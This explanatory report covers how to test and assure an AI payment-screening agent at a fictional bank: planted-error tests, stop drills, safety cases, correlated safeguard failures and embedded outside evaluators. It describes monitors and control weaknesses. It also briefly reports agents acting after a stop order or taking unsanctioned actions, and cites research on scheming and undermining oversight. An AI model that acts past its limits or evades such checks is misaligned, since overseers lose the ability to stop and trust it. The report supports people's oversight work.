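It is hard to show that any of these regimes prevents harm. All grid operators in the scheme have to test, so nobody can compare them with similar operators that do not. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to reveal much about the exercises, which mainly show how well staff perform in exercises. A drill that begins with an announcement also does not prepare staff for the most dangerous kind of loss, which is one they do not notice. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed, and its operators worked for more than an hour without realising it.

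Aviation has better evidence about the skill itself. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots were tested, and their hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing a failed instrument. The bank's analysts may likewise remember how to look up a name but be slow to notice that five small payments belong together, so the drill should include some linked payments.

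### Planting errors in everyday work

A takeover drill tests whether people can do the work without the agent. Normally they supervise it, and they can do that badly for months before anyone notices. Van de Sande and colleagues describe automation bias as a failure of judgement in which clinicians defer to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong.

The effect can be very large. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%, so the bank cannot assume that its senior analysts are immune.

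The bank can measure this by planting errors in the approvals that analysts handle every day. In a hypothetical example, the team creates 60 large payments that the agent appears to recommend but that an analyst should refuse. Some go to an alias of a sanctioned company, and others have an account number that does not match the invoice. The team plants roughly three a day over a month of about 13,000 approvals and leaves the normal workload unchanged. If an analyst approves a planted payment, the payment service discards it, so no money leaves the bank.

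Suppose the analysts catch 51 of the 60. The catch rate is 85%, but a sample of this size leaves a good deal of uncertainty. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p that is close enough to the observed rate:

|0.85 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/60)

This gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 92%. If the bank had required at least 80%, the test would not settle the claim, because the true rate could still be lower. At the same catch rate, the bank would need about 250 planted errors to settle it. Figures for individual analysts are even less certain. An analyst who catches eight out of ten has an interval of 49% to 94%, which is too wide to justify a warning or a bonus.

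The result also depends on which errors the team plants. Obvious errors inflate the catch rate, so the team should base them on real mistakes the agent has made and report easy and difficult ones separately. Planting too many errors can also inflate the rate. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the bank put its 60 errors into a single day's 600 approvals, the analysts would soon expect them and probably catch more than usual.

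An unannounced test measures how well the analysts normally do. If they know that it runs this week, they will read every case carefully, and the result will show how well they can do when they try. Expectations can also lower performance. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

Secret tests can damage trust between staff and managers, so the bank should tell the analysts that planted errors appear throughout the year, without saying when. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Knowing that any case might be a test probably makes people more careful all year, which is useful as long as the bank keeps planting errors.

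An occasional announced test helps explain a poor result. If the analysts catch 95% of errors when they know about the test and 70% when they don't, they have the skill but lack the time or attention to use it. The bank should then check whether four minutes per case is enough before it pays for more training. If they catch 70% both times, they may not know what to look for, and the monthly practice sessions are a good place to teach them.

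## Acting on the results: failed checks, shared weaknesses and independent review

When the fictional bank's analysts caught 51 of 60 planted errors, they neither met nor clearly missed its 80% requirement. The agent was still proposing payments the next morning, so someone had to decide whether the same analysts could keep approving them. Every check, even one that nobody carried out, leads to a decision like this.

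### From a result to a decision

Srivastava keeps three separate records. The test result holds the counts. The evidence assessment gives each claim one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The deployment decision, which a named person signs, states what the system may do and until when. If the bank kept only one record, a tester might write "passed" beside 51 out of 60, and a manager who later read it would have no reason to look at the numbers.

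A claim is unresolved if the sample was too small, the test went wrong or the test never took place. Recording such a claim as passed would reward teams for testing less. Three trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, and a team that runs no trials will never find a failure. If the bank misses a check, it can rely on the previous result until that result expires. After that, the claim is unresolved, whatever the reason for the missed check.

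The decisions in the table largely follow Srivastava's. He adds "escalate", for cases where the person in charge lacks the authority to decide.

| Decision | When it fits | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with conditions | The evidence supports every important claim, but small defects remain | The agent keeps working while an engineer corrects two wrong times in the traces by Friday |
| Restrict | A claim is refuted or unresolved, and a tested control outside the model blocks the harm | The agent may hold payments but not release them |
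| Repair and retest | The team knows the fault | Someone other than the engineer who made the repair repeats the failed test |
| Withdraw | Serious harm has occurred, or the failed safeguard was the only barrier | Staff halt the agent and start the takeover plan |

A restriction has to block the harm itself. Cutting the agent's share of the traffic to 5% would still leave it handling 1,000 payments a day, each as likely to go wrong as before. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava accepts a traffic limit only alongside a control that keeps the harm from reaching anyone.

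Taking powers away from an agent should be easier than restoring them. The bank's shift leader can restrict the agent without anyone else's approval, because a mistaken restriction only delays payments. Someone with less at stake should approve restoring its powers. For high-consequence systems, Srivastava wants an approver who neither ran the tests nor heads the business that uses the system. An approver who makes an exception has to record a reason and an end date, and the exception doesn't change the claim's status. He admits that if the tests were poor, a record can satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system.

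### One quarter at the bank

In this invented quarter, three checks point in different directions.

| Check | Result | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | All frozen runs agreed in 93 of 100 cases, against 92 at approval, and the agent decided all 20 known cases correctly | Supported, for cases like these |
| Provenance audit | The live prompt differs from prompt 14, the approved version | Refuted |
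| Stop drill | The payment service refused the agent's requests two minutes after the order, and the limit is one minute | Refuted |

Twelve working days earlier, an engineer had added an instruction to the prompt without approval. Under this instruction, the agent was to judge a payment by the customer's history if the sanctions search timed out. Under prompt 14, it would have referred the payment to an analyst. The traces show that the agent released 240 of 240,000 payments under the new instruction. The replay did not detect the change because every recorded case contained a completed search. Only one payment in 1,000 had a timeout, so the 100 live re-runs had only about a 10% chance of including one.

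The replay passed, but that doesn't show that the new prompt is harmless, because the replay tested other situations and has no bearing on the stop.

1. The shift leader immediately takes away the agent's power to release payments. Simple rules clear 90% of the traffic and the analysts handle the rest, with the queue growing by 110 cases an hour.
2. Software repeats the 240 missing searches and finds nine possible matches. An analyst clears all nine in about 36 minutes. Had one been a payment to a sanctioned person, the bank would have kept the agent off until it had investigated.
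3. Engineers restore prompt 14 and confirm its hash. They also add a rule to the constraint checker that blocks any release unless the index server's own log contains a completed search. A colleague from another team submits 299 payments with failed searches, and the checker blocks them all.
4. Staff change the stop procedure so that it freezes the payment queue first, 30 seconds after the order. Payments wait in the queue for three minutes, so nothing the agent sends after the order can leave. The freeze works in 59 automated trials, which puts its failure rate below 5%, and once on the live system.
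5. After three hours, the chief risk officer lets the agent release payments again for 14 days. Instant payments, which skip the queue and number about five an hour, stay with the analysts until the agent's access ends within one minute in a new drill.

This is a restriction followed by repair and retest. Continuing unchanged would have let more payments leave without a search. Withdrawing the agent for 14 days would have protected the bank better against unknown faults, but the queue would have grown by 1,100 cases a day. The three-hour restriction leaves a backlog of 330 cases, which the analysts can clear in 11 hours. The bank can justify the shorter interruption because it knows what changed, has checked every affected payment, and has tested controls outside the model for both failures. If nobody could tell who had edited the prompt, withdrawal would be the better choice, since an intruder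 might have changed other things too.

The bank also requires a second person to approve prompt edits and adds timed-out searches to the weekly replay. Srivastava would not count an incident as closed without a change to the tests, such as this addition to the replay.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

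0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

of cases. If everything that defeats the better safeguard also defeats the other, they fail together in 10% of cases. They cannot do so more often, because the better one fails only 10% of the time. If their failures never coincide, the figure is zero. The two separate rates therefore establish only that

0 ≤ P(both fail) ≤ 10%

The true figure depends on how much the safeguards share. Suppose an outage that disables both accounts for half of the better one's failures, or 5% of all cases, and that the remaining failures are independent. Then both fail in

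0.05 + (0.05 × 0.15)/0.95 = 5.8%

of cases, nearly three times the 2% that multiplication gives.

Multiplying miss rates underestimates how often checks with a shared weakness all miss the same fault, and the error grows with the number of checks. If five checks each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, multiplication suggests that all five will miss one such fault in 3,125. But if one in 20 of these faults comes from an assumption that all five checks share, such as a wrong definition of "new payee", all five will miss at least 5% of them, over 150 times as many.

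| What two safeguards share | How one fault defeats both | How the bank can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A logging service that supplies the trace audit and the constraint checker | The service loses the record of a €9,000 payment. The checker's running total is then too low, and the auditor sees an ordinary day | Delete a record in a test copy and see whether a comparison with the ledger reveals it |
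| A team that writes both a rule and its test | The team assumes that all amounts are in euros, so it never tests a payment in sterling | Ask someone else to write tests from the plain-English rule |
| A cloud account that controls both the agent and the stop | The account locks its administrators out. The agent keeps running, and nobody can send the stop order | Lock the account during a drill and stop the payments another way |

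Srivastava assumes that two controls may fail together until someone has tested them with both degraded. To show directly that both fail in under 2% of cases, the bank would need 149 joint trials without a double failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar view in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, based on long experience with aircraft and nuclear software. They have little doubt that adding a differently built backup makes a system more reliable, but think it is very difficult to establish by how much.

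### Connecting claims to evidence

An assurance case explains why a body of evidence supports a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, adopted it after their own disasters.

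After the quarter described above, part of the bank's case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the agent can screen payments with acceptable risk for the next 14 days, under its current restrictions.
  - **No payment leaves without a sanctions search.** Evidence: the checker blocked 299 of 299 attempts. Status: supported, for a failure rate below 1%.
  - **Staff can stop payments in time.** Evidence: 59 automated freezes and one live one. Status: supported, except for instant payments.
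  - **Analysts catch at least 80% of wrong proposals.** Evidence: they caught 51 of 60. Status: unresolved.

The case also needs an explanation of why the smaller claims together justify the main one. In this example they do not yet, because one is unresolved. The chief risk officer would have to record an exception for it or add a safeguard, such as a second analyst for the largest payments. When a new result arrives, staff update the status of the relevant claim and then reconsider every claim that depends on it.

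Bloomfield and Rushby recommend attaching doubts, which they call defeaters, to any part of the argument. For example, someone might object that the index server could log a search as complete when it had only returned a stored answer. The bank must refute the objection or openly accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the same evidence would turn up if the claim were false. In the stop drill, the agent's status light turned red while money was still leaving, so a red light is very weak evidence that payments have stopped.

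Bloomfield and Rushby say AI assurance can fail in three ways: people may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or communicate the result badly. They attribute the first partly to treating the algorithm as the whole system, which leaves out its users and the way updates reach them. In their account, accidents involving modern aircraft came from wrong or incomplete safety requirements, and none came from a failure to verify that the equipment met its specification. For example, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes linked to the plane's MCAS software. The bank made this kind of mistake with its approval rule, which let five payments of €9,000 through.

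They argue that random testing and attacks by hired testers give very low confidence in a model whose workings nobody understands in detail. They prefer to surround the model with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. Both promote their own method, Assurance 2.0, but this advice does not depend on it.

A safety case can be well presented and still be worthless. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft drew attention to how safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that there is little robust evidence that they work as a way to regulate.

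### Keeping the argument up to date

Traditional assurance cases suit systems that change slowly. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence, and changes may come too fast for people to revise the argument by hand.

One remedy is to limit how long a safety case holds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the main claim covers a system and its updates for three months. Outside reviewers asked for a justified period of this kind in a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the developer is building many of the abilities that could undermine this argument.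 The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. They also lacked the hazard analyses behind the case, which the company had not published.

Other researchers, Abeywickrama and colleagues, try to update the argument automatically with a plugin for their nuclear inspection robot. When an engineer saves a changed property, such as a limit on the chance of entering a forbidden zone, the plugin reruns the model checker and rewrites the assurance case, listing one claim for each property with its latest result. They plan to add monitors that would reopen a claim when an assumption fails in operation, but have not built them yet. Engineers still add many of the links by hand. The plugin also cannot detect a missing property, so an argument that omits a hazard would still look complete.

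Language models can draft whole assurance cases, but *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports that most such approaches rely on information learned in training instead of the product's own documents. The resulting cases have the right form but contain unsound or inaccurate arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume of live data, the computing needed to revise arguments and the lack of common standards as obstacles to scaling. It would be sensible for the bank to automate the alert that a claim no longer has supporting evidence, and let a person decide how to revise the argument.

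### Who should do the checking

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Knows the system and can test it every day | Judges its own work |
| Internal audit | Sees internal records and reports to the board | Has the same employer |
| Paid external auditor | Brings outside expertise | The client chooses, pays and admits the auditor |
| Public body | May have legal power to demand evidence | Has limited staff and often arrives after the harm |

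Srivastava's highest level of independence requires an outside party that does not depend commercially on the outcome, so an auditor who hopes to win next year's contract would not fully qualify.

Independent reviewers often have less access to the system, which makes it harder for them to find faults. Gomez and colleagues describe a compromise in which a permanent head of internal audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. They also judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. The bank's own team should therefore run the weekly replay, and internal audit should repeat a sample. An external auditor who comes once a year would do better to examine who can approve changes and whether the stop works.

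Public bodies can force a company to disclose information it would refuse to give an auditor, but the disclosure usually comes late. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit came four months after the Hugging Face attack. Public bodies need outside reviewers too, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when agents in its own tests took unsanctioned actions.

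### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and was seeking this kind of work, but the incident did happen during internal testing.

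Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

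On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or oversight. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

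These terms are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo has access only to agreed claims, models and periods, and to employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI can restrict how much evidence Apollo publishes, though it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. On these terms he is right, because a company does not normally choose which colleagues an employee may talk to.

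Financial ties are a separate problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against other significant business ties of this kind. Nobody has shown that the relationship affected a finding, but readers of a favourable report would have reason to wonder whether it did.

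Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR had proposed private interviews with staff, which would help only if employees trusted that the interviews would stay private.

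The fictional bank could copy the best of these terms into its own audit contract: the auditor has no other business with the bank, the bank cannot veto findings, and the auditor may report what it could not see. The bank can also read what evaluators publish about its model provider. But those findings concern the provider's systems, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not allow evidence from one deployment to be transferred to another, so the bank would still have to test its own prompt, tools and limits.

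### How a checking programme decays

A programme can keep producing reports long after it has stopped finding faults.

| What goes wrong | How it happens at the bank | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tune the system to the tests | Engineers adjust the prompt until all 20 permanent cases pass | The agent does clearly worse on new cases of the same difficulty |
| Exceptions become permanent | A manager renews a 30-day exception every month | An exception reaches its third renewal |
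| People ignore alarms | Analysts close repeated alarms to clear the screen | Staff close more alarms within seconds, or without recording any action |
| Nobody reads the evidence | The monthly report goes into a folder | The folder's access log contains only the author's name |

If the agent gets all 20 permanent cases right but only 15 of 20 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. The bank should then retire some of the old cases and keep the new ones away from the people who edit the prompt.

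Analysts often ignore alarms because they get too many. If they learn that 99 alarms in 100 are false, closing the next one unread is a reasonable habit, but it will eventually make them miss a real one. Removing the alarms that have never led to any action would probably help more than reminding analysts to be careful.

A long run of passes deserves suspicion too. Suppose the bank runs ten checks a month and each has a 5% chance of finding a real problem. The chance of a year without a finding is 0.95^120, or about 0.2%. After such a year, the bank should plant a fault to see whether the checks catch it before treating the passes as good news. Internal audit should choose the fault and collect the four signs in the table, because a team is unlikely to report that it has stopped reading its own reports.
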